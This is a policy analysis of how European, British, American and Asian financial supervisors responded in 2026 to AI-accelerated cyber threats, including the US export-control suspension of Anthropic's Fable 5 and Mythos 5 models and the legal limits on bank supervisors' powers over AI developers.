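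Each bank's team of examiners discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress. The ECB also promised to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, had restricted such comparisons in April.

Comparing banks' plans can reveal problems that no single plan would show. Suppose 80 banks each expect the same software company to supply urgent patches within two days, although it usually takes ten and has never done it in two. The ECB could see that all 80 plans share this mistake, and could warn the banks or raise the matter with the company. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists reliance on a small group of outside providers among the factors that worsen operational risk, so such overlaps are probably common.

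The ECB was still assessing the plans when Buch met euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). It had no findings to report but would share good practices with the industry.

The ECB's annual review showed that banks were starting from a worrying position. It found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92 percent of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, as Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The scores are more informative, because examiners who look hard enough will find some fault at almost any bank. The results came out less than three weeks after the plans were due, so they cannot show whether the plans are working.

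### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) appeared on the same day as the ECB's letter. The board had adopted the warning on 25 June, and the text already mentioned the 31 October deadline, so the two bodies had evidently coordinated.

The ESRB warned that frontier models widen three gaps. The first is between attackers, who can adopt a new model quickly, and banks, which have to keep services running and obey rules as they adapt. The second is between rich institutions and poorer ones, which can't afford equally good defences. The third is between Europe and the places where the AI companies it depends on are based, so the ESRB wanted measures to give European institutions timely access to new models. The ESRB expected AI to strengthen banks' defences gradually over the next few years, which leaves a dangerous period in the meantime.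 It added that there is currently "no fully effective mitigation framework" for attacks that hit many institutions at once.

The warning does not legally oblige anyone to act. EU law lets the ESRB issue warnings and recommendations, but not orders. An authority that receives a recommendation has to report what it has done or justify doing nothing, but a general warning carries no such duty. The ESRB had already issued a recommendation on cyber risk in December 2021, calling on European authorities to prepare a joint response to major cross-border incidents, and they set up a framework for exchanging information and coordinating.

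A warning was a reasonable choice in June, when the ESRB could describe the danger better than the remedy. It had some effect through the ECB, which cited it in a letter telling banks to take immediate measures. But the letter covers only large banks, while the warning concerns the whole financial system, including insurers and payment systems. The ESRB said it would reassess the threat every quarter and consider further action. It could, for example, recommend that all national supervisors collect the same figures on unpatched flaws.

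### Responses outside the euro area

The table draws mainly on a comparison by Crisanto and colleagues, with the ECB included for contrast.

| Authorities | Main steps in 2026 | What they asked of firms or offered them |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Letter to chief executives, July | Written plans by a fixed date, then a comparison |
| United Kingdom | Joint statement, May; review of several firms, September | Faster action under existing rules |
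| Australia | Letters to industry, April and May; roundtables | Stronger basic defences, with a checklist for boards |
| Hong Kong | Circular and task force, June | A review of defences, and exchange of threat intelligence |
| Singapore | Task force with the banks' association | Shared information and guidance |
| Japan | Public-private meetings; formal request to firms | Short-term protective measures |
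| United States | Federal Reserve speeches and testimony | Regular discussion, with flexibility over methods |

Britain acted almost eight weeks before the ECB. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates firms' conduct, told financial firms to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". According to a note, the statement reinforces existing messages and is not intended to introduce new expectations. The authorities therefore didn't need to consult on it, and they could still enforce the operational resilience rules behind it. But the statement didn't require firms to submit anything, so the authorities had to find out separately whether firms had made changes.

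The FCA asked several firms about their experience and heard that AI was finding flaws faster than firms could deal with them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* adds that firms still rely on specialists to confirm that a reported flaw is real, judge whether it matters to them and decide what to repair first. A bank that buys a better scanner without hiring such specialists may only get a longer list of reported flaws.

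Australia's bank supervisor urged firms with early access to frontier models to share what they learned with their peers. This is an easy way to help banks outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes. Hong Kong and Singapore made such sharing part of their task forces' work. Japan's working group includes technology firms as well as banks, government agencies and the central bank, so some of the people who write patches can hear from those who have to install them. Bessent and Powell's April meeting with bank chiefs apparently did not include technology firms.

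Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wanted supervisors to talk regularly with banks of all sizes and let them adopt AI in ways that suit their business. This flexibility also makes banks less likely to have identical defences. However, the Federal Reserve did not send banks a common request for plans or figures. New York State's financial regulator was more specific, and issued guidance on extra measures for periods of heightened cyber threat, including ways to reduce the number of systems an attacker can reach.

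In July, Andrew Bailey called for closer international cooperation on testing frontier models before their release and on recovering from attacks. In August, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, he wrote to the G20 group of large economies asking that firms prepare for simultaneous disruption. The board cannot give orders to financial or technology firms, so it relies on national authorities to act on the letter. The letter's main contribution was asking firms to prepare for shared failures, which a bank's own action plan may leave out.

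### Patch now or test first

All these authorities want banks to fix vulnerabilities faster, but a bank that installs a patch too fast may cause an outage, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in July 2024.

Suppose a bank has an urgent patch for its payment software. Installing it untested carries a 5 percent chance of an outage costing $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Three days of testing would cut the chance to 1 percent and the expected loss to $0.2 million, saving $0.8 million. But the flaw would stay open while the bank tests, and a break-in would cost $100 million. The bank should therefore test only if the chance of a break-in during those three days is below 0.8 percent.

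In 2024, when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit, the chance of an attack during testing might have been 0.1 percent, and the bank was clearly right to test the patch first. If attackers need only hours in 2026, the chance might be 2 percent, and the bank should install the patch at once, even though the patch is no safer than before. For a server that attackers cannot reach from the internet, the old figure may still be about right.

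The number of patches makes the choice harder. The ESRB warned that if too many critical patches arrive together, banks may have to leave flaws open or test less. For example, if a team fully tests ten patches a week and 1 percent of them still cause an outage, the bank would have about five outages a year. If the number of patches doubles and the team halves the time it spends on each, the failure rate might rise to 2 percent. The bank would then have about 21 outages a year, four times as many as before.

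Neither calculation includes the harm to other banks. If 100 banks install the same faulty patch on the same night, they may all stop making payments at once. They could reduce this danger by having ten banks install the patch first while the other 90 wait six hours to see whether it works. At the higher rate of attack in the example, the delay adds about $0.17 million to each waiting bank's expected loss, but it could avoid most of the $1 million loss expected from an untested patch. Every bank would rather be among the 90, so supervisors could help banks agree on a rota, or ask the waiting banks to compensate the first ten for any outage.

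### Rules that slow repairs

Banks do not make this choice freely, because financial rules require testing. The supervisors' instructions in 2026 did not remove the conflict between speed and stability. The ECB wanted rapid repairs "while maintaining operational stability", and the British authorities wanted firms to limit the operational risks of moving faster. Both aims are sensible, but a manager handling an urgent repair may be able to achieve only one of them.

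The manager's incentives probably favour delay. The manager can be blamed for approving an untested patch that stops payments, but nobody will question a three-day wait if no attack comes. Supervisors could correct this by saying in advance that they will not punish a short outage if the bank had good reason to patch urgently and recorded its reasons.

Crisanto and colleagues cite a related argument from the Institute of International Finance, which represents banks and other financial firms. The institute wants authorities to tolerate more planned downtime and treat it as a sign of responsible security rather than an operational failure. Its members would benefit from this leniency, but the argument is right for brief, announced shutdowns to repair a dangerous flaw. Authorities should not extend the same tolerance to shutdowns that leave critical payments unmade at the end of the day.

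The ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) describes the delay as a way to give banks more time to prepare for the new threat. The ECB also offered to adjust inspections and other supervisory work case by case, possibly including deadlines for fixing less urgent faults if the repairs would occupy the same technical staff.

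This relief frees people to work on patches, but it does not shorten any test. Buch wrote that the requirements of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act remained valid, and the ECB has no power to suspend an EU law. The delay also means that the ECB will wait five more months for figures it can compare across banks. The action plans fill some of that gap, but they describe what banks intend to do rather than what they have done, which a questionnaire can record.

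### Are the existing rules enough?

Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, think authorities already have the framework they need. Under international standards, banks should identify their critical operations and what those operations depend on, manage patches and rehearse recovery. Frontier AI mostly helps attackers use familiar methods faster, so banks should speed up the familiar defences too. The authorities they studied had generally reached the same view.

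The pace of model releases is a good argument for this position. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol 50 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, whereas an ordinary financial rule can take a year. A rule written around one generation of models would be out of date by the time it took effect. There is also some evidence that existing rules work. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) notes that in June the EU's three financial supervisory authorities reported relatively few cybersecurity cases among major technology incidents. But the authorities counted past incidents, so their report is weak evidence about attackers with much better tools.

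The ESRB's view is that no fully effective framework exists for simultaneous attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's confidence. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. A rough answer now could well be more useful than a careful one in 2028. For instance, the ECB could send banks a page on the most common faults in their plans before it finishes the full comparison.

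Acting quickly can also do damage. An order to install every critical patch within 48 hours might cause more outages than attacks would. Authorities should therefore prefer rough measures that they can easily reverse. Where the law allows, supervisors could try lighter patch testing for internet-facing systems for three months, then compare outages and break-ins before extending the trial.

The ECB found weaknesses at 92 percent of lenders, which partly supports both sides. If most banks fall short of the current rules, supervisors should enforce those rules before writing more. But telling banks to do the same things faster is unlikely to be enough if nearly all of them still fall short after years of supervision.

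The institute's case is persuasive for duties a bank can carry out alone, such as keeping an accurate list of its software. It is much weaker where two duties conflict, as testing and speed do, or where the bank depends on someone else's patch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of hardware and software to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027. Crisanto and colleagues accept that some gaps remain, and they want banks that use AI agents to log what the agents do, limit their access to other systems, require human approval for important actions and have a reliable way to stop them.

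### Banks that cannot keep up

The ECB's letter does not apply to smaller euro-area banks, which national authorities supervise. A&O Shearman expects those authorities to make similar demands. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has created a division for short "IT spotlight" inspections. These take far less time than full reviews, so BaFin could inspect more banks.

Faster patching is a heavier burden for a small bank because much of the cost does not depend on the bank's size. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one qualified person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At $150,000 each, they cost $750,000 a year. That is 7.5 percent of profits for a bank that earns $10 million, and less than a hundredth of one percent for a bank that earns $10 billion. The small bank may also struggle to find five qualified people, even if it can pay them.

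Supervisors normally apply proportionality, which means asking less of smaller and simpler firms. Australia's markets regulator repeated this principle in its May letter, but also insisted that firms be able to show their defences work. These two aims can conflict, because small firms can face the same attacks as large ones. The ESRB warned that the weakest link could affect the stability of the whole system, and the simulations of Fedwire payments showed that outages at a few well-chosen small banks could leave a very large one short of cash. It would be safer to relax the standard for banks with few important connections than for all banks below a certain size.

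A small bank that cannot install a patch within two days could also meet a faster standard by showing that it can switch off the vulnerable service within two hours and manage without it until the patch is ready. Customers might lose online banking for an evening, but an intruder would have less chance of getting in. This works only for services that customers can do without for a while, which rules out the ledger.

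Closing online services also works badly if hundreds of banks have to do it at once. Small banks often rent their software, so a flaw in one vendor's product could make 300 of them close their online services on the same night. Customers who cannot see their money may fear that it has gone. Demanding 300 separate plans would do little to prevent this, since only the vendor can write the patch. The supervisor would do better to press the vendor, if it has the legal power to do so.

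## The June 2026 suspension of model access and the legal limits of supervisors

A supervisor can tell banks to use better tools, but another authority may cut off access to them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which controls exports and does not supervise banks, ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. No bank supervisor had the power to order or stop this.

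### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing. The government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

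Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Lutnick's letter also cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

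The suspension applied to all customers, as the ESRB says, but Crisanto and colleagues write that Anthropic disabled the models for all foreign users, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) also describes a suspension for users outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that the order covered only foreign nationals but that the company had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. On 30 June, Anthropic said this was because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government's statements describe a licence requirement for foreigners, which fits Anthropic's account.

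| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US institutions, with most foreign partners still waiting |

The network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they could still use the older Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly lost its access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

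Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5 after two weeks of daily talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that his list of approved institutions included companies and government agencies, and that their foreign employees could use the model too. Crisanto and colleagues add that the list included banks. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A listed bank therefore could not safely rely on keeping its access.

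On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, as Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported. Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government on foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, so banks abroad regained only part of their access that day.

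### A trade power applied to an AI model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such a letter does not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). Even that review would not have included the Federal Reserve or the Treasury, so Commerce had no obligation to ask how the order would affect banks that were using the models to find flaws.

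The legal basis for the suspension was weak. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which they treat as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses an AI model over the internet receives its answers without receiving the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

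Commerce's best reply is that a user can extract some of a model's technology by asking it enough questions and training a rival model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that computers run. That is also possible but laborious, yet Commerce does not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

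Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied within hours, because it could not wait for a ruling while facing criminal penalties. That risk made Commerce's power effective even though its legal basis was doubtful.

The order also made it harder to believe that the government's testing programme was optional. Ten days earlier, the President's order on AI had set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release, and the White House text says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Commerce then required a licence under a separate law. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the testing really is now. Kessler implied fairly clearly that it is not entirely voluntary when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the President's framework.

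Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what evidence and standards he had used, and whether he would apply them to other developers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They were right to ask, because a developer that does not know the standard cannot meet it in advance, and a bank cannot judge how long its tools will remain available. These problems remain even when a government has good reasons to stop a dangerous release at short notice and needs to keep some of the evidence secret.

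### Banks that depend on another country's decision

British banks were already waiting for access to Mythos before the June order. On 29 May, Andrew Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model for a trial, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026). After the order, the British government asked Washington for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also had to negotiate with the White House over a product that a private company was willing to supply.

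Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that by mid-July very few banks in Britain had access, and most of those were the British operations of American lenders. Two banks in the same city, under the same supervisor, could therefore have different defences because their parent companies were based in different countries.

Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported that several Japanese financial institutions had gained access on 2 June. Two weeks later, a journalist asked the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, about the suspension, as recorded in *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) from Japan's Financial Services Agency. The journalist assumed that some institutions could still use Mythos, so they may have kept the older version. The journalist also recalled a post in which Katayama had said that the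 understanding between the two countries' finance ministries was unchanged. Such an understanding may help, but the department that issued the order was not a party to it.

The suspension probably did little immediate damage to banks' security. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, some users kept Mythos Preview, and other Anthropic models kept working. Most banks also already had more known flaws than they could repair. A longer suspension would be more serious if banks relied on one model for patching or if attackers had a comparable one.

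European supervisors could not guarantee banks access to the models. The ECB's July letter told banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) obliges them to manage the risk. But DORA does not entitle a bank to any particular tool, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out. The ESRB warned that a foreign government could use access to frontier models as leverage, and that European institutions could not assume they would get future models early.

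One response is to build models at home. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the only prominent EU-based developer of such models. Harriet Rees, the British government's adviser on AI in banking, wanted Britain to develop its own models and build relationships with AI companies in France and China. A domestic model would protect banks from a decision in Washington, but only if it were good enough to find the flaws that attackers' models find. Building one that good could take years and a great deal of money. Buying from China would add a second foreign government whose decisions could interrupt supply.

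Downloading an open-weight model is a cheaper way for a bank to protect itself against losing access. A bank that keeps a copy on its own computers can go on using it whatever any government later decides. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The bank would have to check the model carefully and would find fewer flaws with it than with the best closed model, but it could keep searching.

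The American concern about foreign access was still legitimate. Semafor reported that US officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A government has reason to control who gets a tool it believes could help a hostile army. It could do this with less harm to allies by agreeing in advance which central banks and payment operators would keep access during a dispute, and what security they would need.

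### What supplier laws allow

Bank supervisors have some power over technology suppliers. In the United States it comes mainly from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company to do certain work, the bank's federal regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act covers tasks such as posting deposits, calculating interest and preparing statements, along with other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar functions. Regulators have used it to examine companies that process accounts for hundreds of small banks.

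The Act does not mention AI developers, but some of their work could fall within it. If a bank uses an AI model to prepare customers' statements, an examiner could reasonably ask how the developer protects the data, what happens if the model stops working, and who checks the results. The Act less clearly covers a model that searches the bank's code for flaws, since that is not obviously a clerical or similar function. Banks also often access models through a cloud company, which puts another contract between the examiner and the developer.

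Even on a broad reading, the examiner's authority covers only the services a developer provides to banks. It would not extend to the developer's decision to sell the same model to the public, or to a developer with no bank customers. The agencies do not publish a full list of the suppliers they examine, so outsiders cannot be sure whether they have examined an AI developer.

Credit unions, which are member-owned financial cooperatives, have a bigger gap. Congress gave their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), power over vendors in 1998 because it was worried about the year 2000 problem, but the power lapsed at the end of 2001. The NCUA can still ask a vendor to cooperate, but the vendor may refuse. In late 2023 a ransomware attack on one technology supplier caused outages at about 60 credit unions. The NCUA could question the credit unions but had no right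 to examine the supplier.

Restoring the NCUA's power to examine credit unions' vendors would be a modest and useful reform. The GAO has recommended it, and bank regulators already have a similar power. Vendors object that they would face more examinations and pass on the cost. Regulators could limit that cost by sharing one examination of a vendor that serves both banks and credit unions. But the reform would let the NCUA examine Anthropic or OpenAI only to the extent that they provided services to credit unions.

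The EU has gone further by overseeing some suppliers directly. Under DORA, the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate some technology companies as critical. They consider how many important financial firms rely on a company, whether those firms use it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the authorities designated their cloud businesses for the services they provide to financial firms.

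Designation gives one of the three authorities the right to request information, inspect the company and recommend changes. That authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, on a company that obstructs this work. For a company with turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the penalty could reach €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

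The penalty does not apply to a company that cooperates with an inspection and then rejects the recommendation. The company has to explain its refusal, and the authority can publish the refusal. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. This is a strong threat against a cloud company that wants to keep its bank customers, but it would be a poor way to discipline an AI developer whose model banks use to find flaws, because the banks would lose the model while attackers kept whatever tools they had.

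Britain's regime for critical third parties is similar. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can set resilience rules for the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector, require tests and incident reports, and investigate. In July 2026 the government designated the first four, all American cloud providers, according to Seers. It had not designated any company specifically for developing AI models.

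### The limits of guidance and pressure

A supervisor that has no power to give an order can still give advice, but in the United States that advice now carries less legal weight. The main banking agencies adopted rules in 2021 under which guidance does not have the force of law and examiners may not criticise a bank for "violating" it. Examiners can cite guidance as an example of good practice, but they must base any finding on a law, a rule or the bank's own unsafe conduct.

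Congress can also overturn guidance that legally counts as a rule. In 2013 the agencies told banks to be careful about lending to companies that already had a lot of debt. The GAO decided in 2017 that this guidance was a rule, so the agencies should have submitted it to Congress. Guidance telling banks to install every critical patch within 48 hours might also count as a rule.

The August 2026 rule on supervisory findings narrows the options further at banks under the OCC and FDIC by tying findings mainly to financial harm at the bank concerned. An examiner could issue a finding against a bank that gave an AI agent free access to its payment system, but it would be much harder to justify one against a bank merely for buying from a developer whose public release had endangered other banks. Senator Warren had already warned, in a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, that regulators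 were curtailing the powers they used to police unsafe cyber practices. The agencies respond that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork, and that clear limits would direct them to real dangers. That is a fair criticism of trivial findings, but it does not address dangers that banks share.

Private persuasion has a constitutional limit, which the US Supreme Court described in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, then New York State's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their other legal violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of such clients.

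The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association could pursue its claim against Vullo. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing or suppressing the group's speech. The justices considered Vullo's authority, her words, how the listeners understood them, and whether she had mentioned bad consequences for refusing. They assumed the allegations were true because the case was at an early stage. In 2025, an appeals court decided that Vullo had immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

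The case leaves supervisors free to do most of what they did in 2026. They can still ask a bank to patch a server, because that request doesn't penalize anyone's opinions. They take a greater legal risk if they press banks to drop an AI company. The Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If an examiner then privately told banks to stop buying from Anthropic, a court might ask whether the reason was security or the company's public position. A supervisor with a real security concern should put the evidence in writing and apply the same test to Anthropic's competitors.

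If a supervisor asked a website to remove an open-weight model that helps attackers, the developer might argue that publishing the weights is a form of speech. American courts have not settled whether it is. The supervisor would have a stronger case for removing a specific working exploit than for removing a general-purpose model.

Banks heed supervisors' requests partly because supervisors can examine and punish them. Under *Vullo*, that same power may lead a court to treat a request as a threat.

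### Proposals for more authority

Financial authorities could test models before release. Bailey renewed his call for international cooperation in July, arguing that "no country can seal itself off" from systems that cross borders. In the United States, the voluntary framework gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The Treasury is helping to design the process. The Federal Reserve has a good claim to take part because it runs Fedwire and could use the model on its own code.

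The value of those 30 days depends on how fast software makers can patch flaws. Suppose testers need five days to find a serious flaw in a common payment program, and its maker needs 20 days to write a patch. Banks then have five days to install it before the model goes to anyone else. If the maker needs 40 days, the patch arrives 15 days too late. Officials would still learn from the testing which systems to watch, and they could ask the developer to wait. But the developer could refuse under a voluntary scheme, and under Commerce's approach it might not know the consequences of refusing.

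The EU's AI Act gives European authorities a firmer legal basis to act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

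The Commission holds these powers, not the ECB. Without any new law, the ECB could tell the Commission which kinds of attack would do most harm to payments, so that the Commission's experts could test for them. The Act is less useful against dependence on foreign models. It regulates the models that companies offer in Europe but does not make them offer any, so the Commission cannot order a sale that the US government forbids.

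Rohit Dhawan, the British government's other adviser on AI in banking, suggested that the UK could designate AI companies as critical suppliers alongside the four cloud providers. This would make sense for a developer whose model many banks use in important services. Supervisors could then examine how its systems might fail, make it rehearse an outage, and require it to report incidents. They could also ask banks how they would manage if they lost access to the model with 90 minutes' notice, as happened in June.

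Designation would not protect British or European banks from a repeat of the June order. DORA requires a critical supplier from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there. But the American export rules count companies incorporated abroad as foreign nationals, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, so the order would have applied to the subsidiary too. Designation also depends on how much banks rely on a company, so it would not cover a developer whose model is popular with criminals but not with banks.

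In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring frontier AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The law would also let the government block dangerous training and require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

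Such a law could fix part of what went wrong in June. Anthropic said then that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process based on technical facts. With evaluators already inside the company, officials would be less likely to learn of a problem three days after release. However, the proposed wait would delay the building of the next model rather than give banks 60 to 90 days to patch before a release. To help banks, lawmakers would have to add a separate period for defenders.

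David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. The objection has some force, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor can. Lawmakers could address it by applying the rules only to models above a high level of capability and having the government pay for the testing. The objection is a weaker defence of the existing arrangement, in which Commerce can stop one company's product by private letter and leave its competitors alone.

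### The case against giving bank supervisors the job

Bank supervisors know little about testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have spent years building simulated networks and learning how models behave. A central bank that tried to do the same would compete with them for the same few specialists and probably get worse results. It would do better to give these institutes a copy of a typical payment network to attack.

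A frontier model also affects hospitals, power stations, scientists and ordinary users. A bank supervisor has a legal duty to think about banks, so it might block a model that slightly increases the risk to payments but is very useful in medicine. It might also approve a model that is safe for banks but dangerous for the electricity grid. An authority that can weigh all these effects should decide whether a model can be released.

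Vetoes also become a problem when many supervisors hold them. If 30 countries' bank supervisors could each veto a model, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 79 percent. A developer might respond by not offering its models in the strictest countries, leaving banks there worse protected. And a supervisor that had approved a model would find it awkward to warn banks about it later.

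These are good reasons not to let bank supervisors decide which models a company may release, but weaker reasons to leave financial authorities out of the decision. In June, the Commerce Department could withdraw a defensive tool without finding out which banks or payment systems relied on it. Congress could require the deciding department to consult the Treasury and the Federal Reserve first, or within a day or two in an emergency. The Federal Reserve might then ask that a payment operator halfway through repairing a serious flaw keep the model for another week.
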